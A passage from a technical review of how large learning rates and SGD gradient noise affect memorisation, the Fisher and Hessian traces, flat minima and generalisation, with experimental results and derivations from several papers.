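| 50% | ResNet | 43.35 | 51.71 | 47.99 | 50.08 |

The Fisher penalty added 18 to 21 points on VGG-11, where it easily beat mixup, and about five on the ResNet, where mixup did better by three to four points. The baseline already used early stopping, so these gains are in addition to any from stopping before the network memorises too much.

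The penalty also slowed learning on correctly labelled images. With 25% random labels and no penalty, VGG-11 had fitted 99.79% of the clean examples and 99.56% of the noisy ones by the end of training. With the Fisher penalty, it had fitted only 79.52% of the clean examples. On the ResNet, the share of clean examples fitted fell from 95.87% to 78.72%. Mixup had a similar effect, with 73.14% on VGG-11 and 77.71% on the ResNet. Jastrzębski and colleagues list the slower learning as a limitation, since it could cause underfitting at very small learning rates.

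A penalty that slowed all learning equally would not support the memorisation argument, so the better evidence is the comparison between networks with equal accuracy on the clean examples. In that comparison, networks trained with the penalty had fitted fewer of the noisy examples. The gradient norm was also larger on noisy examples than on clean ones, and the ratio of the two norms moved towards 1 as the penalty grew stronger.

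The random-label penalty did about as well as the Fisher penalty, and two points better on the ResNet with 50% random labels. Jastrzębski and colleagues take this as a sign that the early phase of training matters, because the two penalties coincide while the network gives all labels equal probability.

These experiments test an explicit penalty and do not vary the learning rate. They show that deliberately lowering the trace can reduce memorisation. To explain its other results, the paper offers the hypothesis that large learning rates also reduce memorisation by lowering the trace.

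### Large learning rates and wrong labels

*Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018) did vary the learning rate, training a network for 120 epochs on CIFAR images with wrong labels. At a learning rate of 0.02, test accuracy was high early on and then gradually fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. At 0.2, it stayed high. In a longer run, the rate started at 0.2 and dropped tenfold after 200 epochs and again after 400. By the end, the network had fitted the wrong labels, even when the noise rate was 90%.

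The large rate therefore only postponed memorisation. Since most schedules end with a small rate, any lasting benefit has to come from what the network learns before then. Consistent with this, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained small networks on MNIST with 25% or 50% random labels and found that those with a higher ratio η/B generalised better even after memorising the training set. You, Wang and colleagues (2019) concluded in *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* that a large initial rate suppresses the memorisation of noisy data, and that lowering it later lets the network learn more complex patterns.

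By contrast, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports that lower learning rates were generally best as the share of wrong labels rose, and that larger batches gave better accuracy in a small convolutional network on MNIST. According to the paper, this is because the gradients from wrong labels roughly cancel and leave a weak signal, which a larger batch measures more accurately. Whether large steps help may therefore depend on whether the main problem is memorisation or a weak signal.

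Large steps can also prevent memorisation by making a memorising solution unstable. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) proves this for denoising score matching, the training method behind diffusion image generators. At a large learning rate, SGD cannot settle on the function that best fits the training data, which is the one that memorises it. The proof covers one-dimensional data and does not guarantee that a larger rate improves the generated samples. It supports the explanation based on instability more than the one based on a gradient-noise penalty.

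### Which patterns the network learns first

*Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) shows that a large initial rate can help even when every label is correct. It uses constructed data with two kinds of pattern. The noisy pattern obeys a simple linear rule, but learning that rule accurately takes many examples. The compact pattern points in one of three nearby directions, where the middle one belongs to one class and the outer two to the other. No linear rule separates these classes, but a neural network can memorise the three directions from a few examples.

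Suppose 20% of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the compact one, and 60% both. With a small learning rate, the network quickly memorises the compact pattern, which is enough to classify 80% of the examples. The gradients of those examples become tiny, so the network learns the noisy pattern only from the 20% that lack the compact one.

With a large learning rate, the noise in the updates keeps changing which ReLU units are active. The compact pattern needs a precise arrangement of active units, so the network can't learn it yet. It learns the noisy pattern from all 80% of the examples that contain it. Once the rate drops, the network learns the compact pattern from the remaining 20%.

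The theorem is about a two-layer network. Let p be the share of examples that contain only the noisy pattern, and let κ² be the ratio of input dimensions to training examples. The test error is at most of order pκ, up to a logarithmic factor, when training starts with a large learning rate and then switches to a small one, and at least of order p when the rate is small throughout. With 100 training examples per input dimension, κ is 0.1, so starting with a large rate makes the test error roughly ten times lower, up to constants and the logarithm.

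This result supports using large learning rates, but not the claim that they work by lowering the trace. Li, Wei and Ma replace minibatch noise with Gaussian noise that is equally strong at every setting of the parameters, so the network cannot be drawn to regions with less noise. The benefit comes from the size of the noise early in training.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by adding a 7 × 7 pixel patch that identifies the class. During training, 20% of the images had no patch, 16% showed only the patch and 64% had both. A Wide-ResNet that started with a learning rate of 0.1 and dropped to 0.004 at epoch 30 reached 87.61% accuracy on images without the patch, compared with 69.89% when the rate was 0.004 throughout.

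Large rates help on CIFAR-10 even without the patch, so Li, Wei and Ma also trained on unmodified images. With the full training set, the large initial rate reached 90% accuracy and the small one 83%. The patch thus lowered accuracy by about 2 points with the large rate and 13 with the small one. With only 10,000 unmodified images, the small rate reached 65%. The 69.89% it reached with the patch is closer to this than to 83%, as expected if the network learned little from images that also had a patch.

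Adding noise to the signals entering each ReLU layer, then fading it out, recovered much of the accuracy lost by using a small learning rate. On ordinary CIFAR-10, it raised the small rate's accuracy from 84.93% to 89.65%, compared with 90.41% for the large rate, in single runs. Geiping and colleagues had found that simple noise did not help full-batch descent, but they added it to the updates rather than to the network's internal signals.

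A patch that reveals the class is a spurious feature, one that predicts labels in the training set but not elsewhere. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) claims more broadly that large learning rates reduce reliance on such features.

### Replacing one training example

A wrongly labelled image can affect a network only if it is in the training set. The argument of Lan and colleagues concerns this dependence for all examples, whether or not their labels are correct. Train a network on a set S, then replace example i with a fresh one, zᵢ′, and train again from the same starting point with the examples in the same order. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two final settings of θ. The algorithmic variability is

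V = (1/N) Σᵢ E[dᵢdᵢᵀ]

The expected gap between test and training loss equals the average difference between two losses on zᵢ′: the loss of the network that never saw it, and the loss of the network that trained on it. Expanding this difference to second order gives

gap ≈ ½ Tr(HV)

so a network overfits more if swapping an example moves its parameters far along directions of high curvature.

This formula needs a stronger assumption than the one Lan and colleagues make. They drop the first-order term because the full gradient is small at the end of training, but that term contains the gradient of the single example zᵢ′, which need not be small. In the earlier task of estimating a mean from N numbers of variance 1 with the loss ½(x − θ)², the full gradient is exactly zero at the sample mean. The true gap is 1/N, but ½Tr(HV) is 1/N², so with 100 numbers the formula gives 0.0001 instead of 0.01.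 The formula is reliable only if every per-example gradient is near zero, as it is under interpolation.

### The two parts of the bound

Lan and colleagues next bound V by comparing the two training runs step by step. The runs differ directly only at the steps that use the replaced example, which come once per epoch. For M epochs at a constant learning rate and a batch size of 1, and leaving out error terms, the bound is

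Tr(HV) ≤ Mη² Σₜ Tr(H Cₜ) + Mη² Σₜ aₜᵀH aₜ

Here Cₜ is the covariance of the gradients at step t over all the examples one could have collected, and aₜ is the gradient of the example used at step t minus the average gradient over all possible examples.

Nobody can compute Cₜ, because it involves examples outside the training set. Statisticians have the same problem when they estimate how a result would vary between samples, and the bootstrap solves it by repeatedly subsampling the one sample they have. Minibatches are subsamples of the training set in the same way. Lan and colleagues prove that the gradient covariance K on the training set approaches Cₜ as N grows. When N is large, SGD's implicit penalty on Γ, the trace of K, would therefore also limit the term with Cₜ.

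Their conclusion that SGD neither estimates nor regularises the term with aₜ looks too strong. If θ changes little over an epoch, the mean of ‖aₜ‖² over that epoch is Γ plus the squared distance between the training-set gradient and the gradient over all possible examples. A penalty on Γ should therefore also lower much of this term.

For a fixed training time ηMN, a large learning rate can improve the bound only by lowering the gradient covariance. Training takes MN steps, so each sum carries a factor of Mη² × MN = (ηMN)²/N, which is the same for any learning rate once ηMN is fixed. Roberts had reached the same conclusion for a single step.

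The argument has three limitations. It requires the curvature to be much smaller than 1/η, so it doesn't apply to training at the edge of stability. The estimate of Cₜ from K fails at interpolation, where K is zero but new examples that the network misclassifies still have large gradients. The argument is therefore most plausible early in training, before the network has fitted individual examples. Finally, the bound gives the most weight to gradient noise along steep directions, but in Beneventano's analysis SGD's implicit penalty is weakest along those directions.

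### Experiments on sample dependence

In the two-parameter problem of Lan and colleagues, each of 30 functions represents one training example. All 30 have a minimum at the point (7, 7), and each also has a second peak or dip at one of eight other points. A training set is a random draw of 30 functions with replacement, so by chance it can contain many that share a dip. In one set, the accidental minimum at (7, 1) was deeper and broader than the one at (7, 7), but SGD still settled at (7, 7), where the gradients varied less between functions. In this case, low gradient variance was a better predictor of the better solution than flatness.

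They also tracked V during training, and sharp drops in its trace coincided with drops in the gap between test and training loss. They chose one starting point because SGD did badly there, and added a penalty on the squared distance between the minibatch gradient and the full gradient. This penalty, which targets the term with aₜ, lowered both the trace and the gap.

Both terms were tested on a regression task with 40 training examples and 100 input variables, only five of which affected the target. Each weight in the model was a product of two parameters, which makes the problem non-convex. Explicit penalties reduced the test loss below that of plain SGD in most settings. With both penalties, and the one for aₜ twice as strong as the one on Γ, the lowest test loss was 14% below the lowest with the penalty on Γ alone. Averaged over random minibatches, the penalty for aₜ is proportional to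 Γ, so it is unclear why adding it helped further.

Their Fashion-MNIST experiment cannot separate the two terms, because it penalised only the squared norm of the minibatch gradient. It also measured test loss, not V, so whether larger steps make a real network less dependent on its training sample remains untested.

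## The Hessian trace of the trained network

Unlike the Fisher trace early in training, the Hessian trace at the end of training, Tr(H), describes the final solution. When Tr(H) is low, small random changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly, and researchers call the solution flat. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat solutions tend to do better on new data. If so, a large initial learning rate could help by leading to a flatter solution, provided its early effect lasts through the rest of training.

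### Sixteen runs from two parents

In 2021, Jastrzębski and colleagues tested whether the early effect persists. They trained two copies of a network on CIFAR-100 for 20 epochs, one with strongly regularising settings and one with weakly regularising settings. According to the appendix, the settings differed in learning rate on CIFAR-100 and in batch size in a repeat on CIFAR-10. They then started eight runs from each network, all with the weak settings but with different random seeds. For every run, they measured Tr(H) at the epoch with the best test accuracy.

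On both datasets, the runs that started from the network with the lower Fisher trace tended to end with a lower Tr(H). This difference persisted even though the weak settings applied for more than nine tenths of the 250 training epochs.

The experiment has only two parents per dataset, however. Any chance effect in a parent's first 20 epochs carries over to all eight of its descendants, so the sixteen runs show how little the later minibatch order matters, but not how reliably strong early regularisation leads to a flat solution. The parents also differed in more than their Fisher trace, because a larger learning rate changes many things. A parent trained with a small learning rate and the Fisher penalty would have tested the trace more directly. The architecture is also unclear, because it is a ResNet-26 in the main text and a ResNet-56 in the caption of the CIFAR-100 figure.

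### Estimating the trace with random vectors

Jastrzębski and colleagues estimated each trace by averaging zᵀHz over 30 random vectors z, a method called Hutchinson's estimator. It works because

zᵀHz = Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ

and zᵢzⱼ averages 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, which leaves only the diagonal entries.

Differentiating the dot product of the gradient and z gives the vector Hz, and the same gradient serves for every z.

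The estimate from a single vector has variance 2Tr(H²), so the error depends on how the curvature is spread across directions. With 30 vectors, the typical error is about 2.6% of the trace if 100 directions share the curvature equally, and about 26% if one direction has all of it.

### Runs separate within ten epochs

Jastrzębski and colleagues also tracked Tr(H) throughout training, with 32 seeds for each setting. On CIFAR-100 they used three learning rates close to 0.001 and three close to 0.01. On CIFAR-10 they used three batch sizes close to 500 and three close to 100. The two groups kept the same order from epoch 10 to the end of training. Epoch 10 was their first measurement after initialisation, so the groups may have separated earlier.

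The groups with larger learning rates or smaller batches always had higher test accuracy. Within a group, where the settings differed by only about 20%, the order of the traces and their link to accuracy were less clear. Tr(H) therefore distinguished settings that differed by a factor of five or ten, but almost any measure affected by the learning rate would probably do the same.

### Drift after a perfect fit

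SGD can also lower the Hessian trace after the early phase of training. In a large network, the parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly form a surface, like the floor of a valley. Ordinary SGD stops when it reaches the floor, because every per-example gradient is zero there. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied SGD with a fresh random error added to the label at every step. The gradients then never vanish, and SGD drifts along the floor towards lower curvature.

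Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, give an example with two parameters, a and b. The model predicts abx, the label is x plus a random error, and the loss is the squared error without the factor ½. Every point with ab = 1 makes the best possible predictions. Write r for the model's error on an example. One step changes a to a + 2ηrxb and b to b + 2ηrxa, so

new (a² − b²) = (1 − 4η²r²x²) × old (a² − b²)

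Barrett and Dherin's model with one training example has the same kind of formula, but its error r vanishes at a perfect fit, so a² − b² stops shrinking. Here the label errors keep r from vanishing, so the shrinking continues. The inputs and the label errors both have variance 1, so r²x² averages 1 on the curve ab = 1. At η = 0.01, a² − b² therefore halves about every 1,700 steps. In Arditi and colleagues' runs at this learning rate, SGD soon reached the curve and then moved slowly along it to a = b = 1 or a = b = −1.

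Tr(H) on this curve is 2(a² + b²), so those two points are the flattest. A run that reaches the curve at a = 2 and b = 0.5 has a trace of 8.5 there and ends with a trace of 4.

In a general network, the noise across the valley causes the drift along it. Let λ be the curvature in one direction across the valley, and let the label errors have variance σ². With squared error, the gradient noise in that direction has variance σ²λ/B. A displacement x then changes by

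x → (1 − ηλ)x + noise of variance η²σ²λ/B

and its variance settles at ησ²/(B(2 − ηλ)), or about ησ²/(2B) if ηλ is small. Steep directions have more noise but also a stronger pull back to the floor, so the variance is nearly the same in all of them. A displacement costs ½λx² in loss. Averaged over time and summed over directions, the cost is

(ησ²/4B) Tr(H)

The average loss is therefore lower at places on the floor where Tr(H) is lower, and its slope pushes the parameters towards them.

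Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) proved in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that SGD with label noise gets close to a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty. For small η, this penalty is the one above. It has the same form as the noise penalty (η/4B)Γ that Smith and colleagues derived, since Γ equals σ²Tr(H) here. But their derivation relies on shuffling, whereas the label errors are independent from step to step. The drift here comes from the change in curvature along the valley. The earlier two-example problem showed no drift under independent draws because its losses have the same curvature everywhere.

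At larger learning rates, the penalty of Damian and colleagues gives steep directions extra weight. The exact form, to be multiplied by ησ²/B, is

R(θ) = −(1/2η) Σᵢ ln(1 − ηλᵢ/2)

At η = 0.01, a direction with curvature 20 contributes 5.3, close to the small-step value λ/4 = 5. A direction with curvature 190, just below the stability limit of 200, contributes about 150, more than three times its small-step value. Label-noise SGD therefore penalizes high curvature more strongly near the edge of stability, though the proof does not cover training at the edge.

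### Why label noise has the shape of the Hessian

The drift lowers the trace because the covariance of label noise is proportional to the Hessian. Take the loss ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)², where fᵢ is the network's output for example i. At a perfect fit, adding an error δ to the label makes the gradient −δ∇fᵢ. The covariance of these gradients is

K = σ² (1/N) Σᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ

At a perfect fit, the part of the Hessian that depends on the residuals is zero. The Hessian H is therefore the same sum without σ², so K = σ²H.

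For two-class problems with the logistic loss, Damian and colleagues flip each label with probability p at every step. The best fit then gives the original label a probability of 1 − p, and K equals H exactly. The predicted probabilities match the label frequencies, so Tr(F) also equals Tr(H).

Other kinds of noise lower quantities other than the Hessian trace, Tr(H). Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, derived the limiting motion for any noise covariance. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the drift lowers the product of the nonzero curvatures, not their sum, which is Tr(H). Arditi and colleagues found that training also doesn't minimize the trace when label errors are larger for some outputs than for others. With variances of 1.6 and 0.4 for two outputs, their formula predicts a first layer with singular values (the factors by which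 it stretches its inputs) of 1.12 and 0.80, although Tr(H) is lowest when both are 1. The networks they trained closely matched such predictions.

Ordinary minibatch noise may not lower any fixed quantity. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever. Blanc and colleagues suggest, however, that ordinary SGD might behave like SGD with label noise on any dataset that is hard to fit. Adding label noise is equivalent to including each input twice, with one label a little above the true one and the other a little below, and no network can fit both. The effect would have little time to act on a network that soon interpolates its training set.

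### The time scale of the drift

The push along the valley floor has a strength of order η, and each step moves the parameters by η times the push, a distance of order η². The parameters therefore need about 1/η² steps to travel a distance along the floor that does not shrink with η, but only about 1/η steps to reach the floor. With η = 0.01 and constants left out, that is 100 steps to reach the floor and 10,000 to move along it.

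The proof by Blanc and colleagues covers about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the parameters move about η^0.4. At η = 0.01, that is about 1,600 steps and a distance of 0.16. The distance goes to zero as η does. Li and colleagues extended the analysis to the full 1/η² steps. As η goes to zero, the path approaches a flow along the valley floor that steadily lowers Tr(H).

In this limit the learning rate sets only the speed, so a rate ten times smaller follows the same path in a hundred times as many steps. Large steps would then help mainly when training time is short. This fits poorly with the experiments of Smith, Elsen and De, where the best rate for test accuracy only halved when they trained 128 times longer, although a rate about 11 times smaller could have covered the same distance. Their runs had no added label noise, so this does not contradict the theorem, but faster drift probably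 doesn't explain the whole benefit of large steps.

### Evidence that the drift helps

Li and colleagues prove that the drift improves predictions in a linear regression where only κ of the d input variables affect the target and each coefficient has the form u² − v². Among perfect fits, minimising Tr(H) also minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which recovers the true ones. SGD with label noise needs about κ ln d examples, while gradient descent from a large initialisation needs about d. With 5 relevant variables out of 1,000, that is about 35 examples compared with 1,000, up to constants.

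Damian and colleagues tested the drift by training a ResNet-18 from two starting points that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly but generalised badly. The first came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. The second had 48%, because they had first trained the network to memorise random labels. They continued training from both points with SGD, flipping labels at random with probability 0.2. The first network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within one percentage point of it.

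Test accuracy was strongly correlated with Tr(H) during these runs, and the correlation was stronger with a larger learning rate. Both quantities changed over the same epochs, so the correlation can't show that the fall in curvature caused the gain in accuracy.

### A limit of 2/η on the trace

Curvature also limits which zero-loss minima SGD can stay at. Wu and Su prove in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, with squared error and a batch size of 1, Tr(H) is at most 2/η at any linearly stable minimum with zero training loss. A minimum is linearly stable if small displacements from it do not grow on average under a linear approximation of the network near the minimum.

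A short calculation gives the bound. Write uᵢ for ∇fᵢ, so that Tr(H) is the mean of ‖uᵢ‖². A step on example i changes a displacement d to d − ηuᵢ(uᵢ·d). If d is random with variance 1 in every direction, its mean squared length changes by

−2η‖uᵢ‖² + η²‖uᵢ‖⁴

Because the mean of a square is at least the square of the mean, the change averaged over the examples is at least ηTr(H)(ηTr(H) − 2), which is positive if Tr(H) exceeds 2/η.

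Full-batch gradient descent limits only the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which can be at most 2/η. At η = 0.1, it can stay at a minimum with 1,000 directions of curvature 10, where the trace is 10,000. At the same learning rate, SGD with a batch size of 1 can stay at a minimum only if the trace is 20 or less.

Wu and Su checked the bound on two small models. One was a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 10,100 parameters, trained on 300 examples. The other was a linear model in which every coefficient is a product of two parameters and only three of the 1,000 inputs mattered. In both, the trace at the end of training stayed close to 2/η as they varied the learning rate η, and SGD's test error fell as the rate rose. In the linear model, the test error of full-batch gradient descent barely changed.

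Classifiers fit the bound's assumptions less well. Under cross-entropy, a perfect fit needs infinite weights, and large networks often keep moving at low loss without settling at a minimum. For that case, Wu and Su derive a weaker limit, on the square root of the sum of squared curvatures. The bound also doesn't explain the branching experiment, because all sixteen runs finished under the same settings and so had the same upper limit. The difference between the two families must have come from the weights their parent runs had reached.

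### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues raised the main objection to flatness in 2017. Multiplying all the weights entering a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing all the weights leaving it by 10 changes the curvature but not the function the network computes. In the two-parameter model, this rescaling takes a = b = 1 to a = 10 and b = 0.1, which raises Tr(H) from 4 to 200. Larger factors can make the trace arbitrarily large, so a high trace does not imply poor test accuracy.

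The objection is weaker when the trace is low, because a² + b² is at least 2|ab| however one rescales the parameters. A low trace therefore limits the function that the model computes. Wu and Su use the same inequality for their ReLU network, where a low trace bounds the path norm. This measure of size does not change under rescaling, and it in turn bounds the gap between test and training error.

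Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, reply that practitioners train with weight decay, which penalises the rescaled version for its larger weights. They conclude that, with weight decay, good minima can't be arbitrarily sharp unless the model is arbitrarily confident in its mistakes.

One can also change the measure, as Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* They multiply each second derivative by the square of its parameter before summing. In the two-parameter model, this adjusted trace is 4 everywhere on the curve ab = 1.

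The same example complicates the label-noise theory. SGD lowered Tr(H) from 8.5 to 4 by balancing a and b, without changing the model's predictions. Some of the fall in Tr(H) in a real network may likewise come from rebalancing that does not improve test accuracy.

Classical statistics gives a more basic reason for doubt. With many examples and few parameters, the expected gap between test and training loss is Tr(KH⁻¹)/N. If K equals H, the product is the identity matrix and the gap is the number of parameters divided by N, whatever the curvature. Shoham and colleagues therefore propose to replace the trace with a soft count of the curved directions,

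Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + ρ)

where ρ is the curvature that weight decay adds to every direction. With ρ = 0.1, curvatures of 10, 1 and 0.01 give a trace of 11.01 and a soft count of 1.99. Raising the first curvature to 100 raises the trace to 101.01 but leaves the soft count at about 2.00.

### How well the trace predicts generalisation

Shoham and colleagues found that the Fisher trace, which they used in place of the Hessian trace, predicted the generalisation gap clearly worse than the soft count or the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a conflicting result for the determinant. Across six tasks, its logarithm correlated negatively with the gap (−0.20 to −0.61), so networks with a larger determinant tended to generalise better. The two studies may be measuring different things, because a determinant without a weight-decay term depends heavily on directions with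 almost no curvature.

The largest eigenvalue is no better as a general guide. According to Shoham and colleagues, Andriushchenko and colleagues found in 2023 that it was sometimes negatively correlated with the gap. An earlier comparison by Jiang and colleagues covered more than 40 measures and 10,000 trained models. Two measures that combined sharpness with weight size had rank correlations of only 0.36 and 0.40 with the gap, where 1 is a perfect match.

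In June 2026, Cheng and colleagues studied sharpness and complexity together without merging them into one number. They trained models with different architectures, optimisers and datasets, and compared them in pairs. A model that was both flatter and less complex than another should have had a smaller generalisation gap, and they counted the exceptions. With suitable measures, the two factors explained the gap well in most settings, though some cases remained unexplained.

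Their results are less favourable to Tr(H) itself. The trace describes how the loss responds to infinitesimally small parameter changes, and in some settings such measures failed. The average rise in loss after a larger random change often did much better, and the size of the change usually mattered more than the choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue. These studies also predict the gap in loss, not in accuracy, and the loss can rise because a network becomes overconfident in its mistakes, even if it makes no more of them.

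Cheng and colleagues point out that a quantity can be worth penalising during training even if it ranks finished networks poorly. Weight decay, for example, often improves test performance, although rescaling can change the size of the weights without changing the function. Similarly, penalising the peak Fisher trace raised test accuracy in 2021 experiments, but its value ranked the penalised runs poorly.

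## When the effect weakens

According to the thesis, large learning rates lower the Fisher trace, a lower trace improves test accuracy, and the lower trace accounts for the benefit of large learning rates. Each claim can fail under different conditions. For example, very large learning rates can keep lowering curvature while accuracy collapses, and with Adam the push towards small gradients may disappear or reverse.

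### Steps that are too large

The penalty formula fails first along steep directions. If the loss has curvature λ along some direction, one step of descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. A smooth flow has the same effect over time η only if its curvature is

−ln(1 − ηλ)/η = λ + ηλ²/2 + η²λ³/3 + …

The formula gives a curvature of λ + ηλ²/2, where λ comes from the loss and ηλ²/2 from the penalty (η/4)‖∇L‖². It omits higher-order terms in η, so it becomes less accurate as ηλ grows. At ηλ = 0.5 it gives 1.25λ, while the exact value is 1.39λ, and at ηλ = 0.9 it gives 1.45λ, while the exact value is 2.56λ. As in the toy model, no gradient flow reproduces the descent steps once ηλ reaches 1. Descent becomes unstable only at twice that curvature, so a network at the edge of stability has directions that the formula cannot describe.

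Large steps also keep a network from settling. In the label-noise model, the variance of the parameters across the valley was ησ²/(B(2 − ηλ)). At ηλ = 1.9, this is 20 times the variance without the ηλ term, and the extra movement raises the training loss.

The June 2026 study *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* trained a fully connected network on MNIST for 20 epochs and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 30, both with a batch size of 128.

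| Learning rate | MNIST sharpness | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 sharpness | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 73,102 | 96.8% | 1,176,416 | 71.7% |
| 0.01 | 7,629 | 98.1% | 386,314 | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 168 | 98.5% | 148,640 | 74.8% |
| 0.1 | 3,668 | 97.7% | 95,287 | 60.9% |

On CIFAR-10, sharpness fell with every increase in the learning rate, but accuracy peaked at a rate of 0.01 and then dropped by 20 points. The study attributes the drop to unstable training, in which the network never converged properly. On MNIST, the learning rate that gave the lowest sharpness also gave the highest accuracy.

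To compute sharpness here, the second derivative along each parameter is divided by the sum of that parameter's diagonal Fisher entry and a small constant, and the results are added up. This differs from both Tr(F) and Tr(H), but it behaved much like the Hessian trace in the SGD runs that varied the batch size, where it was always between about 430 and 500 times Tr(H). If the same ratio held here, Tr(H) fell from 822 to roughly 200 as the learning rate rose from 0.01 to 0.1.

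Each row of the table is a single run, and the sharpness values are noisy. Three MNIST runs at a rate of 0.01 had an average sharpness of 12,285, compared with 7,629 in the table. But CIFAR-10 accuracy varied by about half a point between seeds, so chance cannot explain a 20-point drop.

These runs are consistent with the claim that large steps lower curvature. They contradict the claim that lower curvature improves accuracy, unless that claim is limited to networks that still fit their data. This condition is necessary because, in the extreme case of a multilayer network with no bias terms and all weights set to zero, every per-example gradient is zero, and so are Γ and Tr(F), but the network gives every class the same probability.

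### Networks that fit every example

When a network interpolates its training data, every per-example gradient approaches zero, and so does the penalty on their differences. Under cross-entropy this happens gradually, because the network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores.

For example, if the one-parameter classifier has two training examples, both labelled 1, with inputs 1 and 2, the scores are θ and 2θ, and the loss keeps falling as θ grows. At θ = 2.9, the two gradients are −0.052 and −0.006, so Γ is about 0.0005. At θ = 10, Γ is a million times smaller.

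Weight decay stops this growth. With a weight-decay term of (c/2)‖θ‖² and c = 0.01, θ stops at about 2.9, where the pull of weight decay balances the average gradient. The gradients there still differ from each other.

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that a large learning rate adds to this effect. Weight decay confines the parameters to a region where the loss cannot reach zero, and large steps keep the parameters from settling at the lowest point of that region. In their ResNet-18 runs, the training loss levelled off and fell further only when they cut the learning rate. The average size of the output gradient, which sets the scale of the noise, rose with the product ηc and vanished at small ηc, where the training loss was close to zero.

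They conjecture that the average path then follows a regularised loss,

L + (c/2)‖θ‖² + ηs²‖J‖²

where s is the scale of the noise and ‖J‖² is the mean squared size of the Jacobian. Under their approximations s²‖J‖² is Γ, so the last term is again a learning rate times gradient noise. The approximations are strong. They treat the noise as Gaussian and the output gradient as equally large for every example.

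Two of their results support the conjecture. First, runs with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates ended with the same training loss and parameter norm but different test errors, so the explicit objective cannot explain the benefit of large rates. Second, on Tiny-ImageNet, settings with the same product ηc had similar test errors and Jacobian norms. The best product was about 0.005. Above that, the Jacobian norm kept falling while the test error rose, much as sharpness and accuracy stopped tracking each other in the CIFAR-10 runs of 2026.

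D'Angelo and colleagues compared Jacobian norms after averaging the parameters over many steps. When they instead lowered the learning rate and kept training, as most practitioners do, the trend in the norms across initial learning rates reversed. They suggest that lowering the rate and removing weight decay changes which solution the noise favours. The benefit of a large initial rate to the final network may therefore not come from a smaller Jacobian.

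Interpolation mainly affects how one can test the claim that large learning rates lower the trace. Once a network fits all its training data, Γ and Tr(F) are close to zero at any learning rate, so the comparison has to be made earlier in training, or in networks that weight decay keeps from fitting perfectly. Interpolation also limits when the penalty can act, so any benefit in the Fashion-MNIST network of Smith and colleagues must have arisen before the network fitted every training image.

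### One pass through the data

Language models are usually trained on most of their text about once. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested whether small batches still help in that setting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, and the language model GPT-2-small on C4, a large collection of web text. They also trained an image classifier on ImageNet, but for ten epochs with augmented images, which only approximates a single pass.

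Training for many epochs on a smaller dataset produced the familiar pattern, in which large batches lowered the loss faster at first and then got stuck, and small batches ended with a lower test loss. In a single pass over the data, large batches had a lower loss at every step. This comparison is per update, and small batches use fewer examples for each update, so they can still reach a given loss with less computation.

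The derivation of the penalty explains why the benefit disappears. In one pass through an unlimited stream, every minibatch is a fresh draw from the same source as the test data. The Hessian of one minibatch and the gradient of another are then independent, so the mean of S, the second-order term in the epoch calculation, is

E[S] = ½m(m − 1)H∇L

where L is now the expected loss on new data and H its Hessian. Noise-free descent on that loss gives exactly the same term, so Γ has no effect on the mean path at this order.

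This is consistent with the result of Smith and colleagues, which compares SGD with gradient flow on the training loss. That flow uses every example throughout the epoch, so it starts to overfit, which shifts its average position over one epoch by (mη²/4B)∇Γ, towards higher gradient noise. The penalty shifts SGD by the same amount in the opposite direction. In a single pass, the penalty therefore only cancels the flow's overfitting, which SGD does not share, and it can leave a net advantage only when examples repeat.

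Vyas and colleagues also tested whether noise leads training to a different kind of solution. When they switched a run from small batches to large ones, the loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, sometimes shifted right by a number of steps. Switching from large to small batches raised the loss at once, and the run then followed the small-batch curve. They also found that the networks made similar predictions after the switch, so the noise seems to slow training without changing the kind of solution it reaches. They call the noise-free route the "golden path".

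These experiments varied the batch size, so they do not rule out that a large learning rate helps in single-pass training by limiting curvature. But the instability account also predicts that small batches lead to flatter solutions, and if they did so in these experiments, the flatness brought no visible benefit.

Weight decay improved the single-pass runs of Vyas and colleagues, who therefore caution against assuming that a model that never sees an example twice needs no regularisation. D'Angelo and colleagues offer an explanation that does not involve regularisation. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on web text for 50,000 updates. The gap between training and validation loss was close to zero even without weight decay, yet weight decay lowered the final training loss by keeping the parameters small, which makes each step larger relative to their size. When they removed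 weight decay and adjusted the learning-rate schedule to keep the ratio η/‖θ‖ the same, they reproduced the whole loss curve. This worked only in 32-bit arithmetic. In the less precise format that most large runs use, training diverged without weight decay.

A standard bound for least squares describes the trade-off that remains. After t steps, the excess loss is at most about

(1 − ηh)ᵗD² + ησ²

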